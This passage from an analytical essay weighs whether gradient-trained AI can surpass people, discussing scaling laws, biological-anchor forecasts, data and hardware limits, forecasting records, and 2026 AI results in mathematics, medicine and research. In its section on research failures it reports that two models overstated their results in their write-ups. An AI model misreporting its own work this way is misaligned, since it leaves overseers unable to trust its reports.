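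Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent alone is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component. Their own results partly contradict this. On the ImageNet tasks, adding a penalty on large weights to the loss also let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks, though the penalty worked less well on the robot, where it made the weights too small. In any case, the random component is modest, and gradient descent still does nearly all the learning. They write that the problem is "not intrinsic to deep learning", which strongly supports premise 6.

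Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the same ideas, but these experiments did not test that. When the researchers added categories, they kept training on the old ones to exclude forgetting from the test. Nobody has run such an experiment on a large language model, because a systematic study would cost too much. In a cheaper test with handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some. Lewandowski and colleagues found that standard deep networks struggled to keep adapting. Deep linear networks adapted better as they got larger, but they can represent far less.

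Sutton now wants a more thorough change, and calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. According to the article, the planned Oak agent would start with no knowledge of any particular world, learn only from its own experience and pursue a single numerical reward, with the stated goal of superintelligence. Sutton therefore rejects present language models as the route, but not the idea that a learning machine will surpass us. Yet an agent that starts with no knowledge must learn everything slowly at first, so Oak's design addresses the complaint about frozen weights better than the complaint about speed.

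### Copies, pooled experience and Hinton's comparison

Every new doctor has to go through medical school, and what they learn is lost when they die. A network needs to learn medicine only once, because it can be copied. If a million copies of a DeepSeek model are running, its 25 trillion words of training data average 25 million per copy, a quarter of what a 13-year-old has heard. Genewein and colleagues point out that a copy includes the system's memory as well as its program. So a company could have one copy spend months learning a specialism, make thousands of copies of it, and stop them when the work runs out.

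Copies with the same weights can also learn together, by averaging their gradients. A doctor might see two cases of a rare disease in a career. A system working in 10,000 hospitals over the same period would see 20,000, and each copy could learn from all of them. The system collects cases much faster this way, though it still needs as many of them to learn. Pooling works only if the weights keep changing, so forgetting and loss of plasticity matter here too. At present, it happens mostly when a developer trains the next version.

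Geoffrey Hinton questions whether the brain is the better learner. He estimates that GPT-4 has about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet it has learned far more facts than any person. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* quotes his suggestion that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us".

A person lives for about two billion seconds, so the brain has 50,000 connections for every second of experience. Llama 3.1 trained on nearly 40 tokens for every weight. The brain therefore has many connections and little data, while a language model has to store what it learns from a vast amount of data in relatively few weights. Backpropagation may be better than the brain at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections, and worse at learning from a few examples. Hinton's comparison is therefore good evidence that gradient descent is not a poor imitation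 of what brains do, but it doesn't answer the objection that gradient descent learns too slowly. The comparison is also rough, because a biological connection may do more than a single weight.

The *Catapulting* essay draws a practical conclusion from the same figures, though it calls the proposal speculative. If people learn quickly because their brains are large relative to the data they get, then networks with trillions of weights, trained with large steps on a small and varied collection of data, might learn in a more human way. If the proposal is right, making networks larger relative to their data would fix the slow learning that sceptics say scale can't fix.

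### Could a slow learner still surpass people?

On the narrow reading, gradient-based learning has already produced intelligence beyond the human level. AlphaGo Zero needed far more games than any professional plays in a lifetime, but the players it beat gained no advantage from having learned faster. Slow learning is no obstacle when practice games are easy to generate and the rules stay fixed. AlphaStar's trouble with the grandmasters shows that a system that has stopped learning can struggle against opponents who are still learning.

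Premise 6 is most demanding on the broad reading against individuals, which compares one running copy with one expert over the same time, so copying and pooling don't count. The broad reading covers nearly all cognitive tasks, including many that nobody can fully prepare for, such as taking over a badly documented project or getting to know a difficult client. The system has to learn these from its prompt and its notes. It has a large head start, because it begins with most of the expert's knowledge and has less left to learn. That may be enough for a task that takes a week, but on one that takes years, a system that couldn't change its weights would probably fall behind the expert.

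Large groups may be easier to surpass than individuals when it comes to learning speed. The comparison now fully counts the system's copies, their pooled experience, and any retraining the system does on itself during its year of work. Human groups also learn slowly. A research field takes decades to absorb a new method, partly because each member has to learn it separately. A system that needed 1,000 times as many examples as a person could still surpass the group if it could run 10,000 times as many experiments.

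The system would have no such advantage where only a handful of cases exist, as with financial crises or the collapse of states, because running more copies can't produce more cases. But human experts have the same few cases to learn from, so which did better would depend on how much each had drawn from everything else they knew.

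## Whether data and compute suffice, and how forecasts rely on the claim

Slow learning matters less if a developer has a vast number of examples and enough compute to train on them. Premise 7 is that developers can get both. How much they need depends on how fast a network improves as it grows and trains on more data, and researchers have measured this rate.

### What ten times the parameters buys

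In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a formula, or scaling law, to their losses. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann's group went on to build:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calls the irreducible loss. It would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
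- A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β the extra loss from having too little data.

The fit put A at about 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, as *Agentic Large Language Models* reports, and E at 1.69. Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives these losses for Chinchilla and for three larger versions:

| Version | Parameter term | Data term | Loss | Computation |
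|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | 1× |
| Ten times the parameters | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.891 | 10× |
| Ten times the data | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.859 | 10× |
| Ten times both | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 | 100× |

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold removes more than half of the parameter term but lowers the total loss by only about 2 per cent. The next tenfold increase would remove half of what is left of that term. Developers had been making models too large for their data. GPT-3, for example, trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while the best ratio for a fixed amount of training compute turned out to be about 20. Many developers now go well beyond 20 because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

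The general shape of the law has held up better than the details. Researchers have disputed the fitted numbers, according to *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025). *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found evidence that model size and data interact, whereas the formula adds their effects. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to training runs that used little compute and tested it on runs that used more. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew, which is a problem for forecasters because they have to extrapolate a long way.

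### Why lower loss is not the same as more ability

A loss of 1.937 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent. A hundred times as much computation raises this to 16 per cent, and at the loss floor it would be 18. These small differences multiply from token to token, so over 1,000 tokens the larger model gives the actual text a probability about 10⁵³ times as high. Neither comparison shows whether the larger model can now find a mistake in a proof.

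One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them take much reasoning to predict. Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on reasoning, and that the probability a model assigns to those tokens rises from 10 to 90 per cent. This large improvement would lower the average loss by only 0.002, much less than learning more surnames could, and about a twentieth of the reduction in the table from a tenfold increase in parameters.

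Because errors compound over a long task, ability can also rise suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. On a task of 50 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 99 per cent raises the success rate from 0.5 to 61 per cent. Some sudden "emergent" abilities may therefore result from how researchers score the tasks, as Genewein and colleagues note. On a few tasks, larger models do worse. For instance, when the instructions asked for a different ending to a famous saying, larger models were more likely to give the usual one. For such reasons, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) treats loss as an imperfect proxy and checks its conclusions on language tasks.

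The formula also has no value that corresponds to the human level. Its floor measures how unpredictable text is, and networks became better than people at predicting text years ago. The formula covers only pretraining, but much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought.

### The bitter lesson, and what brute force cannot do

Richard Sutton gave the best-known argument for relying on computation in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he argued that general methods that can use more computation, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in expert knowledge. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because researchers enjoy building in their own knowledge, which often helps for a while.

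Genewein and colleagues object to a crude version of this argument, which says that intelligence is search, so more computation means more intelligence. They argue that brute-force search fails in virtually every domain that isn't a toy, including chess. A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from, so a program that examines every line of play can look only about two-thirds of a move further ahead with ten times the computing power. In Go, with around 250 legal moves, it gains less than half a move. Progress came mostly from searching more efficiently, as when AlphaGo Zero used its network to choose which moves to explore.

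Sutton can accept all of this. AlphaGo Zero learned which moves to explore, and learning is one of his two general methods. That learning also took a great deal of computation. But the objection does count against inferring future intelligence from computing power alone. How much intelligence extra computing power produces depends on whether training finds good shortcuts, so premise 7 is of little use without premise 3. Sutton's lesson is also a generalisation about which kinds of method work best in the long run. It doesn't single out today's language models, and Sutton doubts that they are the way to superintelligence.

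### Biological anchors

To turn the claim into a date, a forecaster needs to know how much computation is enough and when somebody will be able to pay for it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" estimated both. It asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI lists six guesses at the computation required, all based on brains or evolution:

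| Anchor | Basis | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same power, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
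| Long-horizon network | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all six are too low. For comparison, training Llama 3.1 took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The "horizon" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. This is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that runs a company.

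Cotra reached the evolution figure by assuming that about 10²¹ creatures with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one performed roughly 10⁴ operations a second, about as many as a nematode worm. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ operations. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that this counts only the computation done by neurons. A rerun of evolution would also have to simulate the world the animals lived in, which could add many orders of magnitude, so the figure is less reliable as an upper limit.

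Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* describes the anchor method's basic picture as training by trial and error, but the anchors assume different things about gradient descent. The three network anchors assume that a neural network with as much computing power as a brain can be trained to about the same ability with 2020 methods, given enough data. The lifetime anchor makes the stronger assumption that such a network learns about as efficiently as a growing child. The genome anchor assumes that engineers using gradients could search for a good learner much faster than evolution did. The evolution anchor makes the weakest assumption about gradient descent, since it allows for about as much searching as evolution needed.

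For the other half of the calculation, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending would double every two years from 2025 until it reached 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. The result was a probability of about 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives the median as about 2050.

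Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review, finds that the forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but that algorithms improved far faster than expected. Their efficiency grew about threefold each year, while Cotra had assumed 1.3-fold. She had relied mainly on a study of one image-recognition task, and assumed slower progress than the study found because a transformative model would be harder to work towards. She acknowledged that she had spent the least time on this part. With all factors combined, growth was 10.7-fold a year rather than the expected 3.6-fold.

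The growth rate makes a large difference to the forecast. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, and the medium-horizon anchor is about 300 billion times as much. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would take 21 years to cover that distance, and growth of 10.7-fold would take 11. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, the forecast was AGI in 2030. Fast growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. If the true requirement were 1,000 times higher, growth at the measured rate would make up for it in about three years, provided that it continued.

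Events since 2020 have therefore tested the forecast's assumptions about the supply of computation much better than its estimates of how much is needed. The supply grew, and models improved with it, largely as the method assumed. Yudkowsky had criticised the whole approach and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. No such change had come by February 2026, though he was right that Cotra's dates were too late. Nobody yet knows whether 10³⁴ operations, or any other figure in the table, is enough.

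### The direct approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a "direct approach" that uses the scaling law, rather than comparisons with the brain, to estimate how much training a model would need before nobody could tell its writing from a person's. They argue that if a model can write a scientific paper that an expert can't distinguish from one written by a human, it can do the work that goes into the paper.

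The part of the loss above the floor equals the average evidence each token gives a perfect judge who is trying to work out whether a person or the model wrote the text. For Chinchilla this is about 0.25. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs evidence of ln(100), or 4.6, which takes about 19 tokens. For the judge to need 1,000 tokens, the model's loss must come within 0.0046 of the floor, which takes about 10³⁵ operations with Chinchilla's numbers.

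Human judges are far from perfect, so Barnett and Besiroglu allowed for people needing more text than a perfect judge would. If people need ten times as many tokens, the loss can be ten times as far from the floor, and about 3 × 10²⁸ operations are enough. This assumption, which is a guess about how observant people are, reduces the required compute by a factor of three million.

The method assumes that gradient descent keeps approaching the floor as training grows, and that the fitted floor equals the true unpredictability of human text. The hidden-subset problem shows how the second assumption could fail. If text contained regularities that gradient descent can never learn, they would look like unpredictability, and a model could reach the fitted floor without learning them. The method also uses imitation of people as its target, so at most it can estimate how much training is needed to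 reach their level.

Barnett and Besiroglu meant their figure as an upper limit, since a model might become transformative long before its writing was indistinguishable from a person's. This is roughly what has happened in mathematics, where models have proved long-open conjectures after reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out. The early success is consistent with the approach, but it makes the estimate less relevant.

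### Tenfold a year, and what could end it

Genewein and colleagues provide a more recent estimate of the supply side. Three trends combine to increase effective compute, the amount of computing power after allowing for better algorithms:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make computation about three times as productive. Multiplied together, these rates increase effective compute about 11-fold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 1,000 in three years and ten billion in ten. The uncertainty also compounds. If the true rate were fivefold, the ten-year factor would be about ten million, and if it were twentyfold, about ten trillion. Under the Chinchilla law, each tenfold increase in compute, split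 well between parameters and data, removes about 30 per cent of the loss above its irreducible minimum.

Text is the input most likely to run short. The computation used in the largest training runs grows roughly fourfold each year, which under the same law calls for about twice as much data. A developer starting from DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens would need more than 300 trillion within three years. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about that large.

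The shortage looks much worse under the direct approach. By the formula, a model trained with 10³⁵ operations would need around four quintillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many as DeepSeek used. A sceptic makes this objection in *Will scaling work?*, an essay in the form of a debate. A believer gives the good reply that somebody whose main objection is a lack of data has made a remarkable concession, since they accept that a simple method would produce a human-level mind if the internet were bigger. Such a person denies only the last of the seven premises.

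Repeating text helps a little. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same data up to four times is almost as good as having new data, but that the benefit then fades. Models can also generate their own data. If they train repeatedly on their own raw output, they stop improving and can get worse, but Genewein and colleagues point out that a model can first use extra computation to improve or test its output, as AlphaGo Zero did with its search. They leave open whether developers can scale this up fast enough. If developers can, the data shortage would slow progress without stopping it. The prospects seem good in mathematics and programming. Where no reliable checker exists, however, good output is hard to separate from bad, so data will probably stay scarcest in the fields where premise 4 is also weakest.

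**Money and energy** depend on each other, and companies can keep increasing their spending only as long as AI earns enough to justify it. If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still increase effective compute about 4.5-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if costs fell only fourfold a year, a computation that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A pause in investment would slow the growth of the largest systems, but existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. Power stations and data centres also take years to build, and local opposition can delay them.

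Research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out. According to a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, sustaining Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if AI systems become as good as human researchers, tenfold annual growth would multiply their number by 18 in a little over a year, or in nearly two years without the growth in investment. This addresses the shortage of researchers, but the AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments, and an experiment on a very large model uses a lot of the computing power they also need to run.

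### Dettmers's argument from hardware

A more basic objection is that chips are close to their limits. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) stresses that computation is a physical process and complains that people discuss AI as if it were abstract. A chip has to move numbers from its memory to where it does the arithmetic, and the time and energy this takes rise steeply with distance. Dettmers argues that graphics chips reached their best performance for the price around 2018, and that later gains came from improvements that can be made only once, such as storing each number in fewer bits. He concludes that steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources, and he expects this to become infeasible within a few years.

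Moving data can take far more energy than computing with it. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, cites 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching data from memory outside the chip. A multiplication on the same older generation of chips took about four. Chips can reduce the energy used per operation by using each number many times after fetching it. This works well in training, where the same weight applies to many tokens at once, but badly when a model writes a single answer one token at a time.

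Dan Fu of Together AI replied within days, and the company's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his reply. Large training runs often achieve only about 20 per cent of their chips' theoretical performance, and running a finished model often achieves less than 10 per cent. Models also lag behind hardware, so those of late 2025 had been trained on older chips than the ones companies were then installing. In *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a January debate on The MAD Podcast, Dettmers again stressed the movement of data, while Fu stressed the performance that developers still leave unused.

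Fu's reply shows that the limit isn't immediate, but even perfect use of the chips would make training only five times as productive. That equals about eight months of growth at the tenfold yearly rate, and this gain, too, would come only once. The stronger reply is that much of the growth doesn't come from chips. Algorithms contribute the largest of the three factors, and we can infer little from Dettmers's physics about how much they can improve.

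A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physical limits also can't show that human-level intelligence is out of reach. Readers of Dettmers made a similar point, and one suggested that analogue chips might be orders of magnitude more efficient. At most, the physical argument shows that present chips can't support the present rate of growth for long, which would matter greatly to anyone forecasting a date.

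### What experts believed

In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. It found that 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI.

Sceptics often cite this figure against the claim, but the question asked was narrower than the claim. Someone could think that larger versions of the models of 2024 would fall short and still expect networks trained by gradient descent to succeed after a few changes. Genewein and colleagues (2026) take much the same view. They report a fairly broad consensus that even current methods, with elaborate post-training and extra computation at the time of use, are not enough for human-level AGI. But they see work on continual learning and better memory as extending the same approach rather than replacing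 it.

Experts have also misjudged how fast AI would progress. Planned Obsolescence, a publication on AI forecasting, concluded that language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

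### What a missed forecast shows

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) surveys and scores 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

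Todd expected faster progress than most people did and still underestimated it. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he predicted a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September. He explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, so he assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also mistakenly expected scores to rise by the same number of percentage points each time. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20.

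Some forecasts were accurate or may prove too high. Todd thinks his median prediction for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may be an overestimate, and he and most others were right to expect no large effects on employment and GDP by October 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for several benchmarks in 2025 were close to the results. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, for which the median forecast was 20 points too low.

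Individual forecasters also tend to be overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be. An expert's surprise is therefore weaker evidence of an extraordinary event than it seems.

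How much the underestimates should change someone's mind about the claim depends on how much more likely they think such fast progress was if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance that gradient-based learning can surpass people on nearly all cognitive tasks. They believe that progress as fast as that of 2025 and 2026 had a 60 per cent chance if it can, and a 20 per cent chance if it will stall short of that. After seeing the progress, they should raise their probability to 75 per cent. Someone who thinks that a method bound to stall later would have advanced just as quickly at first should not raise their probability at all.

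The record does weaken one common argument against the claim, that most experts doubt it. People who expected a result in 2054 and saw it in 2026 underestimated what the method could do, so their doubts about its final limits deserve less weight. But forecasters need questions with definite answers, so they mostly predict scores on tests that a computer can mark. Reinforcement learning also works best on those tasks, so the forecasters' errors provide much less evidence about work such as running a company or looking after patients.

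Forecasts that set too early a date prove just as little. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was wrong about the date, and most of the methods he had in mind failed, but machines later did many things his critics thought impossible. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, the corrected version of Cotra's model will have failed too. The cause might be a shortage of chips, a fall in investment or a law that limits training, and none of these would show that gradient descent could not have produced AGI.

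## What gradient-trained systems had achieved by December 2026

A finished piece of work can establish that gradient-based learning surpasses people, at least at one kind of task, which a forecast cannot do. The strongest evidence of this sort comes from mathematics, where AI systems went from settling their first fairly well-known open problem to proving the most famous one within six months.

### Six months of theorems

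In May 2026, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, an OpenAI language model resolved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results. They came from an unreleased internal model, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release. One result concerns how many colours are needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians already knew that seven colours are enough and that four are not. The model proved that five are not enough either.

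The release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. Its best-known consequence concerns splitting a network in two. Suppose a company wants to divide its staff into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are separated. Finding the best split is NP-hard, but a fast method known since the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the largest possible number of separated pairs. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is also NP-hard, and that similar limits apply to many other problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, said the proof reads like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics" and introduces a completely new construction.

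Several more results arrived in two days in late November. The determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers are the same sum of products, except that half the terms in the determinant have a minus sign. A computer can calculate a large determinant quickly, but in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparably short series of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Complexity theorists have treated this conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Anthropic released a proof of it on 23 November, and OpenAI released a different one later that day (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

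The next day OpenAI settled how fast a computer can multiply two such tables. For tables with *n* rows, the school method takes about *n*³ steps. The model had already found a method that takes about *n*^(9/4), and it now proved that no method has a smaller exponent. For 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the new method takes a billion steps instead of a trillion. Many experts had been extremely confident that the smallest possible exponent was 2. Aaronson had not shared that confidence, but wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected proving the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

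OpenAI also solved what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. Both concern linear programming, which finds the best plan under limits such as a budget or a number of lorries. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and the best one is at a corner. The popular simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges, so the number of steps it needs depends partly on the distance between corners, meaning the number of edges on the shortest path. Warren Hirsch asked in the 1950s whether this distance is always at most the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, as it is for a cube, which has 6 faces, 3 dimensions and opposite corners 3 edges apart. Francisco Santos found an exception in 2010, but the distance there was only about 5 per cent longer than Hirsch's limit. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture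 was that the distance is always at most some polynomial in those two numbers.

An AI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the proof checker Lean accepted the proof. On some solids, then, even the shortest walk along the edges between two corners is impractically long. The second result is a fast algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Because walks along the edges can be so long, the algorithm has to use another method. Gil Kalai, a mathematician who worked on many of these questions for years, writes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) that major AI-driven results have appeared in all areas of mathematics.

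Scores on benchmark problems rose just as quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. According to QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a revised version in September 2026, including the only remaining problem that no AI had solved. These problems are weaker evidence than the theorems, because somebody already knew the answers.

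### Checking the Riemann proof

A company that tries its model on thousands of open problems will solve some that happen to suit it, and these successes could make the model look more capable than it is. This concern applies less to the Riemann hypothesis because, as Yudkowsky points out in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, people had named it in advance as the test. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

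Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. A proof of that length could go wrong in ways that no reader would notice. It might prove a slightly different statement, for example, or exploit a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out how volunteers excluded these possibilities within a day:

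- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard library, mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the whole proof without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that its conclusion is exactly the library's statement.
- Several checkers, which different people wrote in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

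Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic working with Claude reduced the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of its original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that the short version passed the same kinds of check. No full account that people can read exists yet. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, a working draft, rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

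Some philosophers conclude from this that there is no proof at all. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something that people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. They admit that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. One can accept their definition and still say that a machine settled a question that mathematicians had failed to settle since 1859, which is enough to compare its performance with theirs.

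The objection does identify remaining work. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". A system that surpassed the whole profession would also have to be better at digesting proofs.

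### Diagnosis and choosing experiments

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing MAI-DxO, diagnostic software built around language models, with doctors. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the software was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. This format is closer to real practice than an exam question, but each simulated patient had one correct diagnosis on file and never misremembered symptoms or refused scans.

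Research skill is harder to score. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) isolates one part of it, deciding which experiment to run next. The model Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. The human baseline was the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 experts. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts, so it could match their results with about 43 per cent as much. Models' efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best model nine months earlier would have been about 30 per cent as efficient as the human baseline.

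### Failures in the same months

Models did badly on other tests of research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they had not seen. Each spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

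*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished human work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to give a success rate, but the pattern matches Epoch AI's. The agents could do the technical work but did not turn it into a finding that an expert would accept.

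One likely reason a system that can prove the Unique Games Conjecture would fail to invent a training method is that training experiments give much slower and less definite feedback than a proof checker. An experiment may take hours, and random variation can make a useless change look like an improvement. There is also no equivalent of Lean to reject an exaggerated write-up. TasteVal falls between proving theorems and inventing training methods, because somebody had already chosen the tasks and the measure of success.

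Outside the computer, the record is uneven in a different way. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that, by Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, its driverless cars had been involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That month California barred the cars from freeways because some had failed to stop where almost any human driver would have known to. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The evidence on errands and office work is thinner because there are no accident statistics for them. Williams raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems but would struggle to plan a wedding.

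### The network, the checker and the mathematician

The successes came from systems that combined a trained network with other components. One way to judge how much credit gradient descent deserves is to ask what each of those components contributed.

Lean ensured that the proof was valid by rejecting invalid steps, but it does not suggest good ones. If a proof had only 1,000 steps and each offered ten plausible choices, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences to try, so the system needed a way to choose promising steps. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he calls an amazing use of brute force that did not generalise. The comparison fits in that both chess and Lean have exact rules. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second using a scoring method that engineers had largely written by hand, and nobody could find a proof of this length by brute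 force.

People also built mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Marcus is right that medicine and business have nothing like it, which limits how far the method will spread. Using mathlib does less to diminish the model's credit, because human mathematicians also build on other people's theorems.

How much Alpöge directed the work is harder to assess. By Alpöge's account, it began with two quite different ideas that fitted together in a simplified setting. Alpöge guided Claude to the real problem that resembled this setting, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge expected one example to astonish other mathematicians. The argument needed a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, which means a thousand in a row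 for a sum up to a million. Alpöge admits to little mastery of some of the mathematics involved, so Claude did more than fill in details that Alpöge could have supplied.

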